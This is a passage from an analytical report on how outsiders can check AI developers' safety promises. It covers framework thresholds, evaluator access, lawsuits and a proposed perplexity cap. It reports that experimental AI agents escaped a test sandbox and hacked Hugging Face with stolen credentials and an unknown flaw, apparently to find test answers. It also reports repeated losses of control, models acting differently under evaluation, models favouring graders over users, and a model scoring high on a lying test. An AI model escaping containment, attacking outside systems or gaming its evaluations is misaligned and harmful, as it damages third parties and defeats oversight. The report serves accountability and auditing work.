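Loss of control is a more serious omission. The Preparedness Framework has no category with that name, although some of its research categories cover parts of the problem. A cyber rating doesn't show whether a model can reliably evade monitoring, which is part of the definition of Tier 2 for loss of control. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it published no details of that review for loss of control, in a system card or anywhere else, the complaint has a solid basis, even though OpenAI never promised a number in the framework.

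OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This reply may explain why the system cards follow the older framework, but readers still can't tell from it which tier a model was in or where to find the loss-of-control assessment.

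OpenAI's new framework is also its public summary of how it meets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a passage from the code that requires developers to define tiers for each risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's summary has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and if GPT-6 Astra is in Tier 3 for cyber offence, the summary has no higher cyber tier. The full version of the framework may define the missing tiers, so an auditor should ask OpenAI before alleging a breach.

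### Disputing the trigger itself

The Preparedness Framework's strictest duty applies to Critical models. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, outsiders asked whether that duty already applied. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Calvin as saying that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical model. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report after its review.

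A model can meet the Critical cyber threshold in two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the July models, but conceded that the flaws they used might not have included the most severe kind. One incident is also weak evidence about "many" systems. The second way is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The July attack fits that description better, but the definition doesn't specify what counts as "novel" or "hardened". OpenAI could have settled the argument with its internal test results, which outsiders didn't have.

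The incident also weakened the defence OpenAI had used in February. The models reportedly operated on their own for days, and Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy. OpenAI already rated one of them, GPT-5.6, as High in cybersecurity. If that model had that autonomy too, it needed misalignment safeguards under both OpenAI's reading of the framework and the Midas Project's. An auditor who had scored the February release under both readings would have known to check for those safeguards in July.

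By late August, OpenAI had said that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold. It paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security controls in place, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. "Some internal work" sounds narrower than "further development", so an auditor would want to know which work continued, when OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards, and whether it waited until then to resume the paused work.

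Later that month, OpenAI scrapped the release of a newer Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Outsiders who compare system cards with frameworks would normally miss such a decision, because companies seldom publish system cards for models they hold back. Ad libraries have the same limitation, since they omit the ads that a platform rejected. A list of alleged breaches therefore can't show how often a framework stops a dangerous release.

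### Google's update and xAI's limit

Most of the evidence against Google and xAI comes from the Midas Project's own account. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher treats this as the "material increase in performance" that calls for new evaluations under Google's framework. Part of the gap may come from the extra computation that a reasoning mode uses, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison. But a gap of more than 50 percentage points is still a good reason to ask whether Google ran new evaluations.

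Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. It mentioned additional evaluations only after the Midas Project followed up. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, its equivalent of a system card. The Midas Project infers, plausibly but without proof, that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, the public used that model for seven days before Google published its evaluations.

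Google's promise concerns testing, so if the company ran the additional evaluations, it may have kept that promise. An auditor could call the week of silence a breach only after finding a separate promise to publish the results by release day. The episode is also a good reason to send follow-up questions.

xAI's limit was easier to check because it was a number. The coding model described earlier scored 71.9% on the MASK test of lying, against xAI's own limit of 50%. Gallagher objects to the company's explanation that the limit didn't cover coding models, arguing that the risk of losing control may be greater for models that act on their own, as coding agents do. She may be right, but that is an argument for a better rule. To show that xAI broke the existing rule, an auditor has to find out whether its text exempted coding models on the day of the release.

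xAI could also argue that it never promised in the framework to use the thresholds and procedures described there. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the framework's introduction, which refers to them as ones that xAI "may utilize". SB 53 didn't apply, because xAI released the model in August 2025, before the law took effect.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. That complies with the rule as written, but sampling error matters so close to a threshold. If the test had 1,000 questions, a result of 49% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 52%. A framework with a numerical limit should therefore specify how many questions to ask and how far below the limit the result must be.

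### Complying by changing the rule

A company can also avoid a breach by changing its framework before a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain some of the industry's strongest commitments. It committed Anthropic to apply a set of safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the central commitment to pause. An auditor who compared a later model with the current documents would find no broken promise to pause.

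Anthropic's reasons are worth considering. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Time that Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

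Karnofsky's point applies to every framework in which the company decides whether its own model has triggered a duty. The more burdensome the duty, the more reason the company has to decide that it hasn't been triggered, and outsiders can seldom check. A weaker promise that a company keeps may be worth more than a strict one that it avoids by deciding it doesn't apply. Kaplan's reason is less reassuring, because competition was already an obvious problem when Anthropic first made the promise. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

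OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical cyber model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines Tier 3 in nearly the same words as Critical but doesn't require a halt. OpenAI says it will keep using the older *Preparedness Framework* partly for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". This arrangement can be sensible, because a company may be more willing to experiment with strict rules if a mistake doesn't expose it to a fine. But it also means a breach of the stricter document may not be a breach of SB 53.

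Even careful readers can find it hard to tell which promises are binding. In February, Nolan reported that OpenAI's commitments in the Preparedness Framework were legally binding in California. In July, after OpenAI had named a newer document as its framework under SB 53, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. An auditor should record which document was the company's designated framework on release day and check the model against both documents.

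### What regulators have done

When Fortune asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", Hirst and Hossain write in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*. No regulator appears to have announced a finding or penalty in response to any of the Midas Project's allegations.

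California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July hacking. But the first page of *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Prosecutors may have preferred to use older laws that courts have interpreted many times rather than argue about what OpenAI's own framework means.

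The penalties under SB 53 are also a weak deterrent. If a court treated each of the four risk categories in each of the three disputed system cards as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $12 million, compared with the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives for OpenAI.

The attorney general can demand internal records that the Midas Project cannot, but those demands seem to have produced little so far. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

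## Matching each AI promise to a method, and where inside access is needed

Outside methods work well for checking some of AI developers' promises and hardly at all for others. The table matches eight common promises with the best method available to an outsider without the company's help.

| Promise | Best outside method | What it would prove | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses banned uses | Send forbidden requests, and similar permitted ones, from new accounts | How often the public product complies with requests like these | What other customers ask for and get |
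| The developer bans accounts that break the rules | Run matched accounts, only some of which break a rule, and log every warning and ban | Whether the developer acted against those accounts | How many other violators it misses, and how many innocent customers it bans |
| AI-made media carries a label | Upload AI-made files and real photographs | How often the platform labels each kind correctly | How much unlabelled AI media is in circulation |
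| The developer publishes its reports | Save dated copies and compare them with the deadline | Whether a report appeared, when, and what it covers | Whether the contents are true |
| The developer tests models before release | Compare the system card with the framework, then ask any outside testers it names | That somebody reported a test | Tests the developer left out, and how hard the testers tried |
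| Model weights are secure | Read the security policy and watch for confirmed thefts | A theft proves that security failed | Nearly everything else, including thefts nobody noticed |
| Internal models stay contained | Collect reports from organisations that a model attacked | That a model got out | Escapes that had no outside victim, or that the victim never traced |
| Development pauses at a threshold | Compare the framework with announcements and release dates | That the developer announced a pause or delayed a release | Whether training really stopped, and whether it should have stopped sooner |

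The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. Auditors can produce their own evidence for the first three promises, and the fourth concerns documents that anybody can read. For the other four, auditors depend mostly on what the company writes or on an accident. For example, OpenAI announced on 25 September 2026 that it was pausing the training of its most capable models, and the pause ended on 1 October. Outsiders could record both dates but could not confirm that any training had stopped.

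### Why AI developers leave fewer traces

A forbidden ad that gets past review appears in public, where outsiders can find, save and count it. But when somebody asks a chatbot for a phishing email, only that person and the developer have the reply. An auditor can send similar requests, much as Global Witness sent test ads, but can't search other people's conversations. Nobody outside an AI company could therefore study chatbot conversations the way researchers studied 33.8 million Facebook ads. Apps in a public store are an exception, which is why researchers could test 782 custom GPTs.

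Publishing the conversations would be a bad way to fill this gap. Volunteers could share theirs, as The Markup's panel did with its Facebook feeds, but people who use a chatbot to plan a crime won't volunteer.

Internal work leaves even fewer traces, because no one outside the company sees it. An auditor can't test how well a developer guards its model weights by trying to steal them, because that would be a crime. Developers also have good reason not to publish every detail of their defences.

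For these promises, it helps to ask who outside the company would know about a breach. If a model escapes, the organisation it attacks may notice, and if a developer skips a test, the outside group that usually runs it may know. An auditor can learn more by contacting these people than by rereading the company's documents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. AI agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

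California alleges in its complaint that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. It says about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions. These figures come from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were probably looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

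OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both may be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers. An auditor who logs such statements should note whose data each one covers.

Outside testers could not have predicted this, because test accounts give them access only to released models with their safeguards switched on. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes those safeguards while it trains and experiments with models. Even if ChatGPT had refused every forbidden request an auditor sent, the auditor would not have learned whether an experimental model could reach the internet. System cards would not have helped much either, because they seldom cover unreleased models.

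The attack came to light because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

A less watchful victim might never have noticed, or might have blamed human hackers. Outsiders therefore see a skewed sample of escapes, mostly those whose victims could detect an attack and trace it. A developer with no known escapes may have good containment, or it may have had escapes that the victims didn't detect or trace.

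### What the subpoena and the lawsuit added

Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California subpoenaed the company on 30 September, as part of an investigation that covers the attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

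The most important thing California learned was that OpenAI, by its own account to state investigators, had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had made only 27 such incidents public. OpenAI may have used a broader definition with the investigators, and some of the incidents may have been trivial, so the gap doesn't prove that the company hid anything serious. But outsiders had no way to discover the larger number. California can't say much about the other incidents. It alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them and "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena.

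When California sued in November, it relied heavily on OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. The state calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI also broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire reports that one alleged failure concerns the continuous monitoring described in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Outsiders couldn't test that monitoring, but a dated copy of the framework still mattered because it shows what the company had promised.

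California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the two laws behind the suit, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which can include misleading assurances. The other, public nuisance law, covers interference with rights that a community shares, such as the safe use of the internet, whether or not the company made a promise. If both laws depended on promises, a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

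The fines could be small. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants any profits from the alleged practices. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines or the loss of profits.

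OpenAI's spokesperson pointed Boone to the technical and independent reports the company has published since July, and OpenAI deserves credit for them. He also said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That is a good argument for investigating the other labs, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. California has not yet proved that allegation. The lawsuit should at least produce more evidence than the subpoena did, because each side can question witnesses under oath and ask a judge to enforce its requests for documents.

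Two days after California sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how the company contains models during research, monitors them during internal use and discloses incidents. An auditor can treat the document as a new list of claims, but would need inside access to check most of them.

### Evaluators who are invited in

AI developers often invite outside groups to test a model before its release. Two of the best known are METR, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Invited testers can produce results that embarrass the developer. For example, OpenAI published the 78% success rate of the institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex.

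But these tests mainly examine the model, while many of the promises concern the company's conduct. A tester who receives a model for two weeks can find out what it does when attacked, but can't tell who has access to the weights or whether anybody reads the monitoring alerts. The July attack was a failure on the company's side. Johnson notes METR's testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain the models through written instructions. Outsiders need access to the monitoring records to find out how well such monitoring works.

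Even the model's behaviour may differ outside the test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI showing that models act differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. Records of ordinary internal use are therefore better evidence of how the model behaves outside tests than another test would be.

Developers have recently begun to let evaluators work inside the company. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four groups.

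| Group | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that its own tests and monitors may have missed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
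| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's work is the most relevant to the July failure, because METR will see monitoring records and has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of the monitors. Apollo's work is the most like an enforcement audit. It will examine four written claims, including one that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Six people working for four months could find an exception to that claim, but they could hardly establish that there are none.

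### The terms of access

The agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' raw written reasoning, selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff in advance and decides whether to grant further requests for access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

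Transluce controls its own report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a serious problem in an experimental model like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, it would tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but it could not tell the public.

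*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a different restriction in Apollo's terms. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours and employees from being quoted carelessly. It could also keep the best evidence out of a report, because an employee's remark may be the only sign that nobody ran a promised test. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to attest to something.

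That right to describe the limits is the most valuable of Apollo's terms, because without it a reader would assume from a clean report that the evaluator had checked everything.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, which is plausible because the accord was vaguer than Altman's pledge. An auditor should score the two promises separately, since OpenAI may be keeping the accord while falling short of the pledge. However, Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

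### How much assurance an audit gives

An "independent audit" can mean six weeks with a few transcripts or permanent access to everything. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, which relies a good deal on what the company provides. The highest is continuous verification that is meant to remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper is linked to AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits.

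OpenAI's pilots look closest to the lowest level, since they last weeks or months and OpenAI decides what the evaluators may see. An auditor at this level could still check some promises, such as a promise to run a particular test before a particular release, because the test should have left dated records.

Promises that cover the whole company over a long period need a higher level. To confirm that a developer's weights are secure, an auditor would have to examine every place where copies exist and keep checking as systems change. A pause that rivals are relying on is even harder to confirm, because each of them will want to know that nobody has quietly resumed training. Asking every developer for the highest level right away would probably be a mistake, because it would be expensive and a large team of auditors with access to everything would create new security risks.

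### Independence and pay

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace. Refusing a fee removes an obvious reason to be lenient, but the evaluator still depends on the company, which can decline to invite it back. X replaced its DSA auditor after a harsh report, and an unpaid evaluator could lose its place just as easily.

Goodfire's role is less independent. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Readers should know that an evaluator has a conflict of interest if the company it examines might one day buy it. The refusal can still be read in Goodfire's favour, since it gave up a great deal of money to stay separate. OpenAI's rules for the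 programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help.

The company's control over timing is another limit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix findings before publication. Allowing that time makes little sense when the finding is that the company broke a promise months ago, because a later fix doesn't change what happened.

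A fee is less of a problem if the company can't choose who receives it. The common fund that the Brennan Center suggested for election pledges would work here too, as long as someone other than the developers assigned the auditors.

### The three dismissed researchers

Evaluators inside a company also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

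The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Korbak is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI could be right that the researchers broke a rule, and a company that shares secrets with evaluators does need limits on who shares what. But if the rule was unclear or managers had tolerated such conversations before, Korbak could be right that they were part of the job. Either way, other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing what staff may discuss with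 an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

The dispute also makes the terms of November's agreements look more important. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Their experience makes their view worth considering, though people who leave a company on bad terms may judge it harshly.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who goes to a regulator or a journalist doesn't need the company's permission. Whistleblowers can supply evidence of what the company knew, like the staff warnings in New Mexico's case against Meta or the leaked documents that confirmed The Markup's findings.

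California's SB 53 protects some AI whistleblowers, but fewer than its supporters had hoped. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who learns that the company skipped a test may have to rely on more general employment law. This gap is serious because the people who notice a broken promise are often not the ones responsible for keeping it.

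Whistleblowers also see only part of a company, and some have grievances. An auditor can treat a whistleblower's account as a lead, look for a document or a second witness, and ask the company a specific question that doesn't reveal the source. Regulators can demand the document. The July attack prompted California's investigation, so the state used its powers only after somebody had been harmed. A credible whistleblower could have given it a reason to start earlier.

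### A cap on capability

The newest proposal would require more checking than any of these routes now allows. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

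The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better predictions lower perplexity, so the cap would be a minimum perplexity.

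This has advantages over the thresholds in safety frameworks. It is a number, so people would argue about it less than they did about "novel" and "hardened" in OpenAI's definition of a Critical model. Developers can also measure it with little compute while a model is still in training. OpenAI has already released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign.

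Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a cap on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is probably the most important. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks, can make the model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Developers who had reached the cap could keep improving their models this way. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what their graders prefer over what users ask for. A cap that encouraged more of this training might make models harder to control.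 The cap would need to be combined with limits on what models can do in practice.

Outsiders could check a published perplexity figure only if the developer first specified several details, such as whether it is measured per token or per character. Suppose two models each assign a passage a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity per token is 2³, or 8. If the other splits it into 125, its perplexity per token is 2^2.4, or about 5.3, although it predicted the passage no better. Measuring per character removes this difference.

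The test needs recent text that the developer has never had, because a model predicts a passage more easily if that passage was in its training data. An independent body could keep such text secret and choose new passages for each round.

With agreed units and secret text, anybody could measure a model whose weights are public. For other models, the tester needs the probability of every token, which developers don't always reveal to customers, so an evaluator would have to run the test inside the company. Even then, the result would cover only the models the evaluator received, but the cap applies to a developer's most capable model. To confirm that no better one exists, an evaluator would need records of every large training run, so Transluce's access to "a handful" of OpenAI's models wouldn't be enough.
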